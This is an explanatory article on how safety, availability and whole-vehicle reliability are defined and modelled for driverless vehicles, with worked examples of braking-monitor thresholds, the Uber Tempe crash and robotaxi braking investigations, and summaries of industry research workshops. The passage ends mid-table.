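# Safety, availability and whole-vehicle reliability models in automated driving

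## What do safety, reliability and availability mean for a driverless vehicle?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, such as a robotaxi or driverless shuttle, without a human at the controls. Engineers want an ADS to avoid hurting anyone and to get the vehicle to its destination, but these aims partly conflict. A vehicle that brakes or stops too rarely will crash, while one that stops too often strands its passengers, blocks the road and risks a collision from behind. A whole-vehicle, or global, reliability model is meant to address both aims. It combines the failure behaviour of hardware, software, perception, traffic and repair into one estimate for a vehicle or a fleet.

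### What changes when there is no driver

The usual reference for the vocabulary is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels. A level describes the roles that the designers intend for human and machine. It belongs to whichever feature is switched on at the moment, so one car can drive at Level 2 in town and at Level 3 on a motorway. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), sets out the division of labour in its standard ISO 21448 as follows:

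| Level | Name | Steering, braking, accelerating | Watching the road and responding | Fallback after a failure | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Human | Human | Human | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Shared | Human | Human | Restricted |
| 2 | Partial automation | Machine | Human | Human | Restricted |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Machine | Machine | Human who is ready to take over | Restricted |
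| 4 | High automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Restricted |
| 5 | Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Unrestricted |

The operating conditions in the last column are called the operational design domain (ODD). They include the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which engineers designed the system. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

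The fallback column matters most for reliability, and SAE International illustrates it with examples of failures. When a camera fails in a Level 1 steering aid, the aid shows a warning and switches off, and the driver has to steer at once. When a radar sensor fails at Level 3, the system prompts the user to take over but keeps driving, more slowly, for several seconds. When a computing module fails at Level 4, nobody is required to take over. A second module has to bring the vehicle to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre used to reach it is called a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). Depending on the failure and the place, it may be a stop in the lane, a drive to the hard shoulder or a return to the depot. If the failure leaves the ADS unable to control the vehicle at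 all, a separate vehicle function called the failure mitigation strategy brings it to a controlled stop in its path.

Switching off is therefore an acceptable response to a fault in a driver-assistance function, and its availability mostly affects comfort. A driverless car on a motorway at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, and its steering has to work for as long as it is moving, so some availability becomes a safety requirement. Schmid (2021) notes that in highly automated driving, a control system does not reach a safe state simply by shutting down after a fault. According to Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch in *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems*, the design needs no fallback mode up to Level 2, the system must keep working for a limited time after a fault at Level 3, and it cannot count on a human at all at Levels 4 and 5.

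### Putting numbers on it

In ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, note that harm here means injury to people, not damage to property or reputation. If a car breaks down in an empty car park and its passenger has to walk home, the breakdown is not a safety failure under this definition, so the lost journey needs a separate measure.

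Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Availability, as Adams (2016), in *Availability*, a short NASA guide, explains, takes in repair as well: it is the probability that a repairable item is working at a given moment or over a given period. The simplest model of both assumes a constant failure rate, written λ. The probability of running for a time t without failure is then

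R(t) = e^(−λt),

and the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ. A constant rate means that the item has no memory, so a part that has run for a year is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. Adams (2017), in *Formulas*, considers this suitable when failures come mainly from random outside stresses. It fits worn brake pads badly, and it is doubtful for software that changes with every update.

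Over a long period, availability settles at

A = MTBF / (MTBF + mean time to restore).

A driverless car that makes an unplanned stop once every 200 hours on average, with each stop lasting half an hour, has an availability of 200 / 200.5, or about 99.75%. Its chance of completing a ten-hour shift without a stop is about 95%, but its chance of lasting the full 200 hours is only 37%, because the mean time between failures (MTBF) is not a guaranteed minimum. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars, two or three would be stopped at any moment, and about five new stops would begin every hour.

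A car that stops for three minutes every 20 hours also has an availability of 99.75%, as does one that stops for five hours every 2,000 hours. Passengers and other road users are unlikely to regard the two as equivalent, and if each stop carries some danger of its own, the first car is exposed to it a hundred times as often as the second. Availability should therefore be reported together with the frequency of stops.

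Availability also needs a definition of downtime. Adams separates the mean time to repair, which counts only the work on unplanned failures, from the mean time to restore, which adds scheduled maintenance and the waiting for parts, people and administration. If 25 minutes of the half-hour stop are spent waiting for a technician and five on the repair, counting only the repair raises the same car's availability to 99.96%. Both figures are correct, but only the lower one counts all the time the car is out of service. An MTBF likewise depends on the definition of "failure", which may mean a dead sensor, an unplanned stop or a crash, and these happen at very different rates.

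If a vehicle needs all of its parts to work and they fail independently, its availability is the product of theirs. A hundred parts with 99.9% availability each give the vehicle an availability of about 90.5%. Independence is a strong assumption, and it does not hold for common-cause failures, such as a power fault that disables several computers at once.

A simulation by Heinrich and colleagues shows how much the measures can differ. They modelled two control units, each running two copies of the driving software. A restart can fix a software failure, but a hardware failure requires a workshop visit. Over 12 simulated months, availability was about 99.8%, while reliability, the chance that the system had never failed completely, fell to about 86%. They defined "safety" as the share of time in which a redundant component could still check the result or bring the system into a safe condition,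 and computed it as 99.7%. The small difference between safety and availability is the time in which a single copy of the software kept running with nothing left to check it.

Heinrich and colleagues define safety more narrowly than ISO 26262 does. They treat safe time as part of available time, so a system that has shut down counts as neither safe nor available, although a parked car may pose no unreasonable risk to anyone. Reliability and safety engineers also disagree about how their fields relate. Craig Hillman, whose company sells reliability services, writes in Mobility Engineering's *Reliability, Safety, and AV Development* that reliability engineers tend to see safety as a subset of their own field, since only some failures end in catastrophe. Safety engineers answer that a failure rate means little until someone has worked out how the failure affects the whole system. Hillman also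 complains that safety teams favour handbook failure rates that are too high, and then add costly redundancy to compensate. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but he is right that the inputs to a safety calculation can also be too cautious.

### Three meanings of availability

An availability figure for a driverless vehicle may refer to a component, a journey or a service. A component is available when it works, for example when the second steering motor responds or the backup computer runs. A journey is available when the vehicle can continue to its destination. A service is available when a rider who wants a trip can get one.

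None of these guarantees the others. A car may lose one of several overlapping sensors and still finish its trip. The daylight-only vehicle on the military base may have flawless components and complete every journey it starts, but it offers no service at night. A fleet with spare cars can maintain service even when individual journeys fail, as long as another car can reach the stranded passenger.

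A vehicle can be safe but unavailable even when all its components work. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 vehicle stops because it detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. If the stop endangered nobody, the only loss was time, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the assistant responds.

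A vehicle can also be available but unsafe, which is harder to notice. ISO gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car in front, with an incomplete specification of that distance. The car follows too closely and could hit the one ahead if it brakes hard. Until then, a log of breakdowns would be empty, because no part has broken, no warning has appeared and the journey has continued. High availability is therefore not evidence of safety when a system can behave dangerously without breaking down.

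### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The cruise control and a broken radar sensor fall under different standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, which are abnormal conditions that can cause a part or system to fail, such as a cracked solder joint or a programming error. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers functional insufficiencies, which are limits that make a function dangerous in some situations even though it works as built. The insufficiency may lie in the specification, as with the cruise control, or in performance, as with a sensor whose range is too short.

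An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's limited perception accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. Braking for the sign is a false alarm, a reaction to a danger that does not exist, while failing to react to a real danger is called a miss.

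ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but it treats the two separately because they need different remedies. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume the intended function is safe and guard against deviations from it. Under ISO 21448, they ask whether the function itself is safe. This matters especially for machine learning, because nobody has written down in full how the software tells a sign from a lorry.

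The distinction also affects reliability calculations. Replacing a broken sensor repairs the vehicle, but restarting software that misreads a certain sign doesn't correct the fault, and the car will probably brake again the next time it passes that sign. The failure rate then depends on how often the vehicle meets the triggering condition on its route, so it can change as soon as the operator opens a new district, even though the vehicle is the same. A constant failure rate λ may still be a fair approximation within one ODD, but using it in another needs a separate justification.

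### What a system does after a fault

Engineers describe a system's behaviour after a fault as fail-safe, fail-degraded or fail-operational, but for years they used these terms loosely. Stolte and colleagues, working in the German research project UNICARagil, list 22 publications on automated driving and related vehicle systems that use such terms without defining them. ISO 26262, the draft of ISO 21448 and SAE's taxonomy did not define them either, so authors supplied their own meanings. Some used "fail-operational" for a system that keeps working in full after a fault. Others used it for a system that keeps just enough function to reach a defined stop, which overlaps with what a third group calls fail-degraded. Authors also applied the terms to anything from a single component to the whole vehicle, often without making clear which.

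Stolte and colleagues base their proposed definitions on whether a fault is present, whether the system can stay in a safe state (one without unreasonable risk), whether it still provides its function, and how well it does so compared with a fault-free system. When a fault occurs, a fail-operational system continues to provide its function at full nominal performance, while a fail-degraded system does so at reduced performance. A fail-safe system stops providing its function and moves to a well-defined safe condition. A system that cannot stay safe is fail-unsafe.

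Each label applies to a particular combination of faults at a particular level of the vehicle. Stolte and colleagues show this with an electronic steering system in which two motors push the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, it exerts no force, so motor A is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the force that the specification demands, the steering as a whole is fail-operational for that fault. If motor B can supply only part of that force, but enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. A second fault, in motor B, could change the steering's label. An engineer would have to know every possible combination of faults to call an entire vehicle "fail-operational" without qualification, and Stolte and colleagues doubt whether those combinations can be fully listed for real systems. Their definitions also leave out functional insufficiencies.

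Under this scheme, a Level 4 vehicle that can still make some of its trips after a fault, or all of them more slowly, is fail-degraded. One that can make none, but completes an MRM and comes to rest in an MRC, is fail-safe, provided that the MRC is a safe state. Stolte and colleagues assume this for their example and leave the proof to further research. Standards differ on whether an MRC is the same as a safe state, and engineers still dispute when stopping is safe. Heinrich and colleagues, by contrast, use "fail-operational" for designs that keep a vehicle working, possibly in degraded form, until it reaches a state of minimal risk. The two usages are compatible as long as it is clear whether a term describes the whole vehicle or one of its parts, because a fail-safe vehicle needs some fail-operational parts, such as the one that switches from the normal driving plan to the emergency plan.

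## Why do safety interventions reduce availability?

A monitor often decides when to switch a vehicle to its emergency plan. It checks the driving function's plans at run time and can override them, but it has to act on uncertain evidence. A radar echo from the lane ahead may come from a stalled car or a steel plate in the road, and the monitor may have less than a second to tell which. The less evidence it requires before braking, the fewer stalled cars the vehicle hits, but the more often it stops for steel plates and the fewer journeys it completes.

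### Where to set the threshold

A monitor can weigh its evidence with a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing that evidence when the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it when there is none. Let p be the probability of danger before the monitor looks at the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of danger, p / (1 − p), by the likelihood ratio to give the odds after the evidence. Braking is the cheaper choice on average when those odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The monitor should therefore intervene when

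likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − p) / p.

Danger is rare at any given moment of driving, so the evidence threshold for intervening is high. A stop on an empty motorway needs much stronger evidence than a stop outside a school at closing time. The threshold is lower when missing a danger would cause serious harm. As long as safe and dangerous situations can produce the same sensor readings, no threshold eliminates both unnecessary stops and missed dangers.

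Bartneck (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that without some threshold for driving on despite an abnormal sensor reading, vehicles would stop so often that they would endanger others. He compares this with speed limits. A universal limit of 30 km/h would make roads much safer, yet societies accept thousands of deaths a year in exchange for faster travel. The cost ratio in the formula is a similar judgement, which engineers cannot measure as they can a sensor's error rates.

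### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A monitor makes one decision per ten-second window, or 360 an hour. One window in a million contains a real danger. The monitor detects 99% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in one in 10,000 safe windows.

Real danger then arises about once every 2,800 hours, and the monitor misses one about every 278,000 hours. False alarms occur at a rate of 360 × 0.0001 = 0.036 an hour, so the car stops needlessly about every 28 hours. The monitor causes about 101 needless stops for each real danger it catches.

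False alarms cause 36 needless stops an hour in a fleet of 1,000 such cars. If each stop lasts half an hour, false alarms alone reduce the car's availability to 98.2%.

Obeying an alarm can be good policy even if only one alarm in 100 is correct. An alarm from this monitor has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900, and the prior odds of danger are about one to a million. Obeying it is therefore worthwhile if a miss is more than about 101 times as harmful as a false alarm. The real ratio is surely higher when a miss may kill a pedestrian and a false alarm delays a passenger by half an hour.

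However, lowering the threshold further soon causes many more false alarms. Suppose the monitor's danger score follows a bell curve in safe windows and an identical curve, shifted upwards, in dangerous ones. Raising detection from 99% to 99.9% then produces about 16 times as many false alarms, or a needless stop every 1.8 hours. At the original threshold, the weakest evidence that triggers a stop is worth acting on only if a miss is at least 15,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, and at the lower threshold this ratio rises to about 1.5 million. Such ratios are much harder to defend when a needless stop can itself injure someone.

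### When false alarms cause harm

In December 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Cruise. It covered both hard braking and immobilisation because, as NHTSA (2022) explained, each turns the car into an unexpected obstacle. The agency had three reports of a Cruise car braking hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind, who then ran into the back of the car.

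Cruise later attributed such braking to software weaknesses that could make the ADS mispredict the path of someone following closely, lose sensor precision because the follower was so near, or react wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the document that closed the case, covers 1,194 vehicles, all of which Cruise recalled. Investigators found 10 collisions among 7,632 hard-braking events, according to The Washington Times (2024), and four of them involved an injury and a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The rate of roughly one collision per 760 events is not the collision risk of a false alarm, because the investigators selected events by how sharply the car slowed, and some of the braking may have been necessary.

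Cruise had already recalled its software once over a safety feature that braked hard in the middle of a left turn across oncoming traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the "reflexive planner" braked because the ADS had predicted a severe head-on collision. The company counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless turns of this type.

The robotaxi company Zoox had two similar crashes within five days in April 2024, both in test cars with a safety driver. In Las Vegas, a car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating to overtake, and the motorcycle hit the car from behind. In San Francisco, the software wrongly anticipated a collision with a motorcycle weaving through traffic and braked, which led to a real collision. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox vehicles contributed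 to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injury. Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect, since the situations were unlikely and the harm was minor, but it recalled the software for 258 vehicles. In terms of the decision rule, the company and the regulator disagreed about how harmful a false alarm is.

Sudden braking can also hurt people inside the car. In September 2026, BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* described a review of US workplace injury records by the news site TechCrunch. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries in Waymo and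 Zoox test cars in 2024 and 2025, including some from swerving. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. These records cover employees, not passengers, and do not show whether the braking was needless. The totals also do not include hours or miles driven, so they cannot be used to calculate an injury rate.

Counts are much larger for driver-assistance systems. In June 2026, after more than four years, NHTSA closed its investigation of "phantom braking" in 695,000 Tesla cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints made to the agency and 25,731 reports received through the manufacturer. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds although the lane ahead was clear, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no crashes or injuries and judged the hazard low, but noted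 that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so the same error may have worse consequences at Level 4 than it did in these Teslas.

False alarms appear to have done more damage in automatic emergency braking, which brakes harder. In 2024, NHTSA had 1,294 complaints of Honda CR-Vs and Accords braking without cause, and it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system's limits. In a separate investigation of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, NHTSA began its engineering analysis with 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries. The Honda figures are allegations that NHTSA was still examining.

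Rear-end collisions alone are poor evidence of needless braking. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, but in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Only a couple may have followed phantom braking. The review did find that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always being too cautious, such as by stopping in the wrong place.

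### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system (ADS) was driving the modified Volvo at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with a human operator at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how Uber had tried to limit false alarms.

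The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld the braking for one second, a step called action suppression. During that second, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, although no alert prompted them to. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. If the hazard was still there after a second, the car braked up to its limit if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

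The data recorded by the car give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the pedestrian; the system classified her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object; the system assumed it was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
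| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, stationary and outside its path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It detected an unknown object partly in its path and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It detected a bicycle fully in its path, with no room left to steer around; action suppression began |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ended; the alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
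| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The vehicle slowed slightly before the alert because it had a right turn planned at the next junction. Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into its lane. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so this was a functional insufficiency, not a fault.

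At 43 mph, a car covers about 19 metres in the one second that suppression lasted. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 7 m/s² from the start of that second would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up that night. With the faster build-up that Uber permitted after the crash, the same braking would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph.

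The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It was more lenient about action suppression than many accounts of the crash suggest. It accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are likely. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking only to soften an impact, and concluded that this rule increased the risk of testing on public roads.

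Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed a needless stop. But Uber reduced false alarms by accepting more missed hazards and relied on the operator to catch them, and a driverless vehicle has no operator to do so.

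### Does better sensing remove the conflict?

After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, let braking force build up four times as fast and made the software remember an object's path when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* reported that Cruise's updates reduced hard braking through better perception, prediction and planning. These cases support an objection to the idea of a trade-off. If poor perception causes both misses and false alarms, developers should be able to reduce both by improving it.

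This is correct for a system that wastes information, as Uber's did when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. But once the software makes good use of its sensors, a curve links the detection rates it can achieve to the false alarms that come with them. Better sensing moves the curve, and the developer must still choose a point on it. In the illustrative example, the bell curves for safe and dangerous windows lie about six standard deviations apart. If better sensors increase that distance to seven, the options are as follows:

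| Sensors and threshold | Dangers detected | Time between needless stops | Time between misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensors, original threshold | 99% | 28 hours | 278,000 hours |
| Original sensors, lower threshold | 99.9% | 1.8 hours | 2.8 million hours |
| Better sensors, set for fewer needless stops | 99% | 1,900 hours | 278,000 hours |
| Better sensors, set for fewer misses | 99.95% | 28 hours | 5.4 million hours |

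A threshold between the last two thresholds would improve both figures, but each by less. The same choice arises in more complex designs, such as when several redundant channels vote on whether to brake.

Driving conditions also affect how much of the gain remains. Uber's report of no extra false alarms came from tests at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph. At lower speeds, a monitor can gather evidence for longer before it has to brake. A developer who uses better sensors to drive faster, or in heavier rain, gives up part of the improvement and has to set the threshold again.

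## What have industry reviews asked reliability research to do?

To set a threshold well, a developer needs to know how often the whole vehicle will stop needlessly, break down or miss a danger, and how these rates change with speed, weather and software. In May 2019, engineers from several transport industries met at the University of Bradford to list what their reliability methods could not yet do. Campean, Delaux and colleagues (2020) turned the discussion into research priorities in *Reliability Research Roadmapping Workshop*. Several of these priorities amount to parts of a whole-vehicle reliability model, and one directly concerns availability.

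### The Bradford workshop

The one-day workshop had 27 participants, 18 from thirteen companies in the UK, France, the Netherlands and Sweden and nine from three British universities. The companies came from the car, aerospace, defence and marine industries. The car industry had the largest group, with four carmakers, four large suppliers and an engine manufacturer. Campean and colleagues mention no robotaxi operator, so experience of running driverless fleets probably had little influence on the workshop's priorities.

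The organisers set three themes: reliability problems that come with rapidly introducing new technology, methods for getting a design right first time, and using machine learning to manage a system's health during its life. Two industry experts opened each theme with talks of up to five minutes. The participants then split into three mixed groups and wrote problems on sticky notes. For each problem, they added the missing knowledge or skills and a direction for research.

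Afterwards the lead author typed up the notes, checked them against recordings of the groups' presentations and merged them into one summary per theme, which the core workshop team reviewed. The aim was to keep every significantly different idea. The results are hard to rank, however, because the published tables do not show how many people supported each idea, so a suggestion from one participant may be listed beside one that all three groups made.

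Campean and colleagues did sort the priorities by their distance from practical use, partly with technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from basic research at level 1 to full adoption at level 9:

| Horizon | Main priorities |
|---|---|
| Fundamental research (levels 1 to 3) | AI in all aspects of reliability modelling; dynamic models under uncertainty; ageing of autonomous systems; resilience over a system's whole life |
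| Medium term (levels 4 to 6) | Ageing and testing of software, including AI whose workings engineers cannot inspect; integrated models of physical parts, software and communication |
| Medium to shorter term | Reliability tools for early design; faster tests; checks of robustness; rules that let companies trust and share data |
| Immediate | Skills in reliability modelling and project management |

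Campean and colleagues want the integrated models to work both at design time and while the system is running. A model that runs alongside the vehicle has to update its failure rates as conditions change. The order of research looks optimistic on this point, because dynamic modelling is in the more distant category of fundamental research.

### From separate parts to a whole system

A physics-of-failure model explains a breakdown by its mechanism, such as repeated heating and cooling that slowly cracks a solder joint. The participants wanted to combine such models with software and communication risks. Companies mostly built separate mechanical and electrical models and used each to check part of a system. They also had simulations that connect real components to a virtual vehicle, but rarely used them to assess reliability.

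Separate models can miss failures that arise from combinations. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth were proven technologies when carmakers adopted them, but they gave hackers a new way to attack cars. Updates can also use up the original safety margins, so an unchanged part becomes more sensitive to failure.

Campean and colleagues observe that "global approaches to reliability assessment of an entire system are relatively rare". They cite a review of reliability methods for electric vehicles that did not systematically consider connectivity or autonomy. They call the missing work "whole system" modelling.

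The participants argued that software ages, even though it does not wear out, because each patch adds complexity, which raises the risk of failure in unusual conditions. Engineers can age a connector in a climate chamber before a car goes on sale, but industry had no comparable method for software. The participants also worried about how an update affects the rest of the vehicle, because changed software can interact with other parts in ways nobody designed. Another concern was the long-term reliability of automated driving features as updates accumulate and regulations change.

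Most reliability models in industrial use produced a single fixed estimate. The participants wanted models that use data from vehicles on the road to estimate the current condition of each one. If a steering motor began to draw more current than usual, for example, the model would raise that car's predicted failure rate and leave the rates for the rest of the fleet unchanged. A more ambitious version is a digital twin, a simulation of an individual vehicle that is updated with sensor data. The participants acknowledged that vehicles have a limited number of sensors, often poorly placed to observe a particular component, and that data quality is still a problem.

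The participants also wanted carmakers and suppliers to share records of how people use vehicles, including rare combinations of heavy use and harsh weather. Many early assumptions about the use of battery-electric cars had proved wrong or incomplete. Companies guard such data, although they have largely the same suppliers and customers, and the participants urged one another to share whatever was not commercially sensitive. They discussed the uncertainties of automated driving but saw a more immediate need for data on technologies about to reach the market.

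### Availability for a given mission

Under health management, the participants asked for risk-based models that evaluate, as circumstances change, whether an autonomous system is available for a given mission. This is the priority closest to the conflict between safety and availability. Campean and colleagues give no formula, but an illustration shows what such a model might calculate.

Suppose a robotaxi has lost one of its lidars. It now makes an unplanned stop every 100 hours on average on quiet streets in daylight, and every five hours on a motorway on a rainy night. Its chance of completing a half-hour trip without an unplanned stop is 99.5% on the quiet streets and 90.5% on the motorway. If a stop on the motorway is also 50 times as harmful, the expected harm from unplanned stops is about 950 times as high for the motorway trip. A dispatcher could reasonably accept the trip through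 the quiet streets and refuse the one on the motorway. The car's long-run availability would not help with this decision, because it averages over all the car's trips.

For this to work, the car would have to assess its own condition. The participants therefore wanted to identify the smallest set of data an autonomous system needs to estimate the state of its hardware, communications and surroundings with a stated confidence.

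They also thought safety would probably drive data standards, and feared that reliability models would remain hard to build as a result. Because ISO 26262 defines harm only as injury, a record designed around it could leave out stops that hurt nobody. Without a count of those stops, researchers can't calculate how often journeys fail.

Seven years later, Steiner (2026) described a gap of this kind in *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security*. The talk, by Wilfried Steiner of the electronics company TTTech, set out research challenges for Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a group of specialists in dependable computing. Steiner noted that California's public data do not show how often remote assistants have to help or which situations leave vehicles stuck, and that some other US states that allow driverless cars collect no such data.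 He asked for guidelines on collecting data about both incidents and remote help. His account fits the Bradford prediction but does not confirm its cause, because he did not blame safety-led standards for the gap.

### Separate teams for safety and reliability

Lost journeys may also go uncounted because no one is responsible for them. In an article for Mobility Engineering, Craig Hillman, the reliability consultant who objected to pessimistic failure rates, described how three unnamed companies organised their safety and reliability teams. At a consumer technology company moving into automated vehicles, both teams reported to the same director. At a leading developer of automated vehicles, they belonged to separate organisations whose heads had roughly equal rank. A long-established maker of car electronics also kept them apart, but it had numerous safety executives, while its most senior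 reliability engineer was only a manager or team leader.

Hillman uses a cooling fan to show how differently reliability and safety teams work. Reliability engineers check that the fan will meet its target failure rate in the expected environment. Safety engineers ask whether its failure could cause a catastrophe and, if so, add a spare or an early warning. If a failed fan only makes a computer overheat and the car pulls over safely, both teams may have done their work properly, but neither has asked how many journeys a year will end this way.

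The split can also be expensive. Hillman describes a manufacturer that duplicated sensing, control, power and braking throughout its vehicle, either because it had little confidence in its reliability work or because nobody could restrain the safety team. By some estimates the electronics in an average car cost over $12,000, and he doubts that duplicating so much made people much safer. He recommends putting both teams in one organisation under someone neutral. His business could benefit from that advice, and three anonymous companies cannot show how common the problem is. *Driving the industry forward*, Intelligent Automation Network's undated interview with Waymo's manager of reliability engineering, offers slight support for his account. It describes the manager's job as keeping the car's electrical components working. A team with that job would have little to do with a car that stops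 because its software has misread a sign.

*Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) suggests reconciling the two fields by ranking hazards by impact and requiring the probability of each to fall as its impact rises. Taken literally, this rule allows an event a thousand times less harmful to happen a thousand times as often. The rule limits harm sensibly, but it could permit so many harmless stops that the service becomes useless, so a separate limit on the frequency of stops would still be necessary.

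The Bradford participants wanted reliability to become everyone's concern and part of systems engineers' basic training. Campean and colleagues write that methods that integrate reliability into early design have succeeded in the car industry. Their example is a method that Campean and two co-authors published in 2013. They give no figures for its effect or for the benefit of the other priorities, such as how many breakdowns a whole-system model would prevent.

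### What other reviews add

A larger group that focused on safety reached some of the same conclusions. In April 2024, 38 specialists met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. They included engineers from the carmaker Stellantis and suppliers such as Bosch, an investigator from the US National Transportation Safety Board, and one person from Waymo. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarises the discussions without attributing views to individuals.

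The Dagstuhl participants stressed that safety is a property of the whole system and that nobody can infer it from the performance of one machine-learning component. They asked for methods that translate vehicle requirements into component requirements, and that combine component measurements into an estimate for the vehicle. The Bradford group's request for whole-system models poses much the same problem. Both groups also wanted to learn from vehicles in service. One proposal at Dagstuhl was to treat the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, as an initial belief and to revise it with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives from the road. Secrecy was an obstacle here too, because companies tend to regard their training data as a competitive advantage.

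Participants at Bradford wanted better quantitative models of almost everything, but those at Dagstuhl thought it might be impractical to predict the safety of an automated driving system (ADS) before deployment from quantitative evidence alone, because the risk is so uncertain and the decisions of machine-learning software are so hard to explain. If so, a reliability model would be one of several pieces of evidence in the safety case.

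Availability came up at Dagstuhl only as part of other topics. One remark was that safety monitors "might over-constrain the system". In a discussion of testing, participants noted that some safe behaviour could greatly reduce performance and asked how to define the trade-off, but they left that question open.

Other specialists have raised the issue of availability, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Hemphill (2022), in *Unsettled Issues in Drive-by-Wire and Automated Driving System Availability*, an SAE International research report, uses the word for how a vehicle behaves after one of its systems fails. This includes how long it keeps operating after a first fault, how well it performs and how much danger it is exposed to in the meantime. Steiner is concerned with whole fleets, and lists the impact of their non-availability among the challenges for 2030 to 2040. However, his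 slides include the Waymo cars that got stuck during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, which suggests an earlier date.

| Source | Who or what lies behind it | Main subject | Treatment of availability |
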